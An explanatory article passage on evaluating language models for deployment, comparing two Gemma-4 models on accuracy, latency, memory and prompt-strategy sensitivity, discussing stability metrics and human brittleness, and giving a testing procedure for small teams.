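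E4B is also faster and uses less memory. With its best prompt, it averaged 3.8 seconds per reply and used 14.9 GB of graphics memory, compared with 7.4 seconds and 48.1 GB for the larger model. The larger model uses only 3.8 billion of its 25.2 billion parameters for each token, but all of them have to fit in memory. It narrowly exceeds a 48 GB limit, so E4B is the better choice at each of the limits that Manik and Wang considered (16, 24 and 48 GB). They measured one request at a time on an H100 processor, and other hardware would give different times.

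Both models belong to the unbeaten set, since one has the higher score and the other needs less time and memory. Qwen3-8B with few-shot CoT is excluded because it scored 0.638, took 7.2 seconds and used 15.3 GB, all worse than E4B's results. The smaller Gemma-4-E2B remains in the set because it needs only 9.5 GB.

Manik and Wang also divide each score by the product of time and memory. Gemma-4-E2B with CoT ranks first on this ratio, although it scored only 0.653. Halving memory raises the ratio as much as doubling accuracy does, an equivalence few deployers would accept.

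### How firm the result is

The larger model's lead of 0.018 with the best prompts could easily be chance. Manik and Wang tested it by randomly swapping the two models' results on individual items many times. These swaps produced a gap at least this large 21% of the time (p = 0.21). After the Holm correction for the seven comparisons they made, the p-value is 0.85. The uncorrected p-value implies a standard error of about 0.014, so the true difference could plausibly be anything from a lead of 0.01 for E4B to a lead of almost 0.05 for the larger model.

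In another check, the larger model came first in 926 of 1,000 random subsets of the data. Each subset contained nearly half of the available items from three benchmarks and the same 238 MATH problems, so the subsets resemble each other far more than new test sets would. The result therefore doesn't mean that the larger model has a 93% chance of being better.

The larger model's drop from zero-shot to CoT is much better established (corrected p = 0.0003). None of the differences between E4B's three strategies was significant. The evidence that the larger model is more sensitive to strategy therefore seems stronger than the evidence that its best prompt beats E4B's. But E4B's lead in average score is just as small, and Manik and Wang did not test it.

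Some of the sensitivity comes from the unreadable TruthfulQA replies described earlier. That benchmark accounts for 0.0215 of the larger model's 0.052 drop with CoT, or about two fifths, even though it makes up only a tenth of the score. Leaving TruthfulQA out and rescaling the other weights gives these scores:

| Without TruthfulQA | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.794 | 0.772 |
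| Average | 0.752 | 0.765 |
| Worst | 0.701 | 0.761 |

The same model still wins under each rule, although the models now tie at a q of about 0.38. The larger model's range grows from 0.077 to 0.093 because few-shot CoT had been its best strategy on TruthfulQA. Its few-shot losses come almost entirely from GSM8K and MATH, where the length limit may have cut off replies. A deployer who allows longer replies might find a smaller gap between strategies.

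The winner also depends on the task weights. If TruthfulQA counted for more than about 24% of the score and the other weights kept their proportions, E4B with few-shot CoT would have the best single result. Manik and Wang list E4B as the winner under equal weights too, but their accuracies correspond to a tie, with both models getting 726 of 952 answers right. On the larger samples, E4B leads by 0.002. *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (2026) similarly reports that a simple mean over datasets and a mean weighted by dataset size can disagree on whether two systems differ.

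Choosing a separate strategy for each task narrows the gap further. With the best strategy on each benchmark, the larger model would score 0.783 and E4B 0.775. These figures are slightly too high because the best strategies were chosen on the same items used to score them.

Another weakness of the example is that Manik and Wang used a single wording for each strategy, so the averages don't measure how either model would handle the phrasing and typos of real users. A company that plans to let its staff write their own prompts would have to test that separately.

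### Objections to rewarding stability

A stable model can be consistently wrong. Rabanser and colleagues measure the consistency of repeated runs as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs in which the agent completes a task. The result is 1 whether the agent always succeeds or always fails. This is a good reason not to choose a model by stability alone, but the average and worst scores already count every wrong answer.

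Sadrieh leaves always-wrong items out of the variance so that they don't look stable. Suppose a model always gets 60 of 100 items right, always gets 30 wrong, and gets the other 10 right with half of the phrasings. Its average variance is 0.025 over all 100 items but 0.036 over the 70 it can solve. This works less well for multiple-choice tests with many prompts. With four options and ten prompts, a model that guesses at random will get 94% of the items right at least once, so almost all would count as solvable. It is simpler to report how many items were always right, always wrong or sometimes right.

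Another objection is that a penalty can count the same failure twice. Suppose nine prompts score 80% and one scores 50%. The bad prompt lowers the average to 77%, which reflects the whole loss if users choose among the ten at random and every error does equal harm. With λ = 1, the penalty subtracts another 9.5 points. Xie and colleagues found that instructions with higher average scores also varied less, so the average may already reward much of the stability that the penalty is meant to capture. But they compared instructions, so the pattern may not hold between models. In Cao and colleagues' tests, Gemma-1.1-7B had both a higher average and a higher standard deviation than the 2-billion-parameter version.

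A penalty on the standard deviation can lower a model's score even when one prompt improves and none gets worse. If ten prompts all score 80% and the developer improves one of them to 95%, the average rises to 81.5%, but the standard deviation rises from 0 to 4.7 points. With λ = 1, the penalised score falls from 80% to 76.8%. The worst score and low percentiles never fall when a prompt improves. A penalty is easiest to defend where inconsistency does harm beyond the errors themselves, for example if two customers with the same complaint receive different decisions.

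It is desirable for a model to be sensitive to a useful instruction. Scoring models higher for small ranges would have lowered GPT-5.2's score for responding to the safety rule in Cartagena and Teixeira's tests. It therefore makes sense to measure stability only across changes that should make no difference, such as paraphrases and typos. Each prompt strategy can then be assessed separately, so the larger Gemma's range of 0.077 doesn't matter to a developer who always uses the zero-shot prompt.

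People also change their answers when the instructions change. In *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, Li, Papay and Klinger (2025) gave five open models four labelling tasks, such as rating how offensive a text is or naming the emotion in it. They collected 100 answers for every combination of model, text and prompt. For two of the tasks, they also gave human annotators ten versions of the instructions, and ten people labelled each text under each version.

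Both people and models were more likely to change their answers when the instructions used different labels or a different label format, but typos and a reversed label order affected the models more than the people. A model that changes its answers when the labels change is therefore not necessarily at fault, since new labels can change the task itself. It is more reasonable to expect stable answers when the instructions differ only in typos or label order.

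The comparison somewhat favours people, because Li and colleagues deliberately included versions that had changed the models' answers the most. The tasks were also subjective, so the study doesn't show how people and models would compare on questions with one right answer. Even a model as consistent as human annotators might not be consistent enough for a company that uses it to make thousands of decisions.

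### A test for a small team

The following procedure compares three models with 500 labelled items and about 7,900 calls.

1. Before testing, write down who will write the prompts, what an error costs, the lowest acceptable accuracy, and the limits on price, delay and memory. Choose the decision rule from these, so that the results can't influence the choice.
2. Collect 500 real items in the proportions expected in use, and set 200 of them aside. If the items have answer options, vary their order. In *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification*, a small model favoured the first option by 10.6 percentage points.
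3. Run each model on 100 of the other 300 items with one clear prompt for each of three strategies, and leave enough room for complete replies. Read some of the replies and fix any marking errors. Then keep the two most promising models.
4. Run both finalists on all 300 items with the same ten wordings, and send one wording twice to measure noise. If the developer will control the prompt, use ten wordings of each model's best strategy. If users will write their own, collect ten typical prompts from them, including hurried and misspelt ones.
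5. For each model, record the average, the worst prompt's accuracy, the share of unreadable replies, and how many items were always right, always wrong or changing. Compare the changes between wordings with the changes between the two identical runs.
6. Apply the chosen rule. For the best-prompt rule, pick each model's prompt on the 300 items and compare the two models on the 200 unused ones. For the average, use a bootstrap over items and wordings to get a confidence interval for the difference.
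7. If the interval includes zero, choose the model that is cheaper, faster or more stable.
8. Keep the items and prompts, and run the test again before changing the model or the prompt.

Many comparisons will end at step 7. If one model is right and the other wrong on 20% of items, confirming a 1.8-point lead like the larger Gemma's would take about 4,800 items. With the 200 unused items, the standard error of the difference is about 3 points, so only a lead of 6 points or more would be clearly detectable.

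Checking prompt wordings for faults matters more in a small test than in a large one. Mizrahi and colleagues found that removing faulty paraphrases hardly changed how models ranked by best or average score, but they had around 200 paraphrases per task and didn't check the ranking by worst score. With only ten wordings, a single faulty one could determine which model has the higher worst score.

A team that needs only the average can skip most of the calls in step 4 by picking a wording at random for each item, as Mizrahi and colleagues did for OpenAI's models. One pass over 300 items then takes 300 calls instead of 3,000. The estimate is less precise and doesn't show which answers change with the wording.

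A team without labelled data can't select a best prompt, so *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* treats robustness as a practical requirement in that situation. The team can still run steps 3 and 4 and count how often the answers change, but someone should also check the accuracy of at least a small sample.

Agents need more repeated runs, because their actions vary as well as their final answers. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times with the original instructions and also tested five paraphrases. Their customer service benchmark had only 26 usable tasks, so each task counted for almost 4 percentage points of accuracy. A team with so few tasks should examine each failure, since one unauthorised refund may matter more than the difference between two averages.
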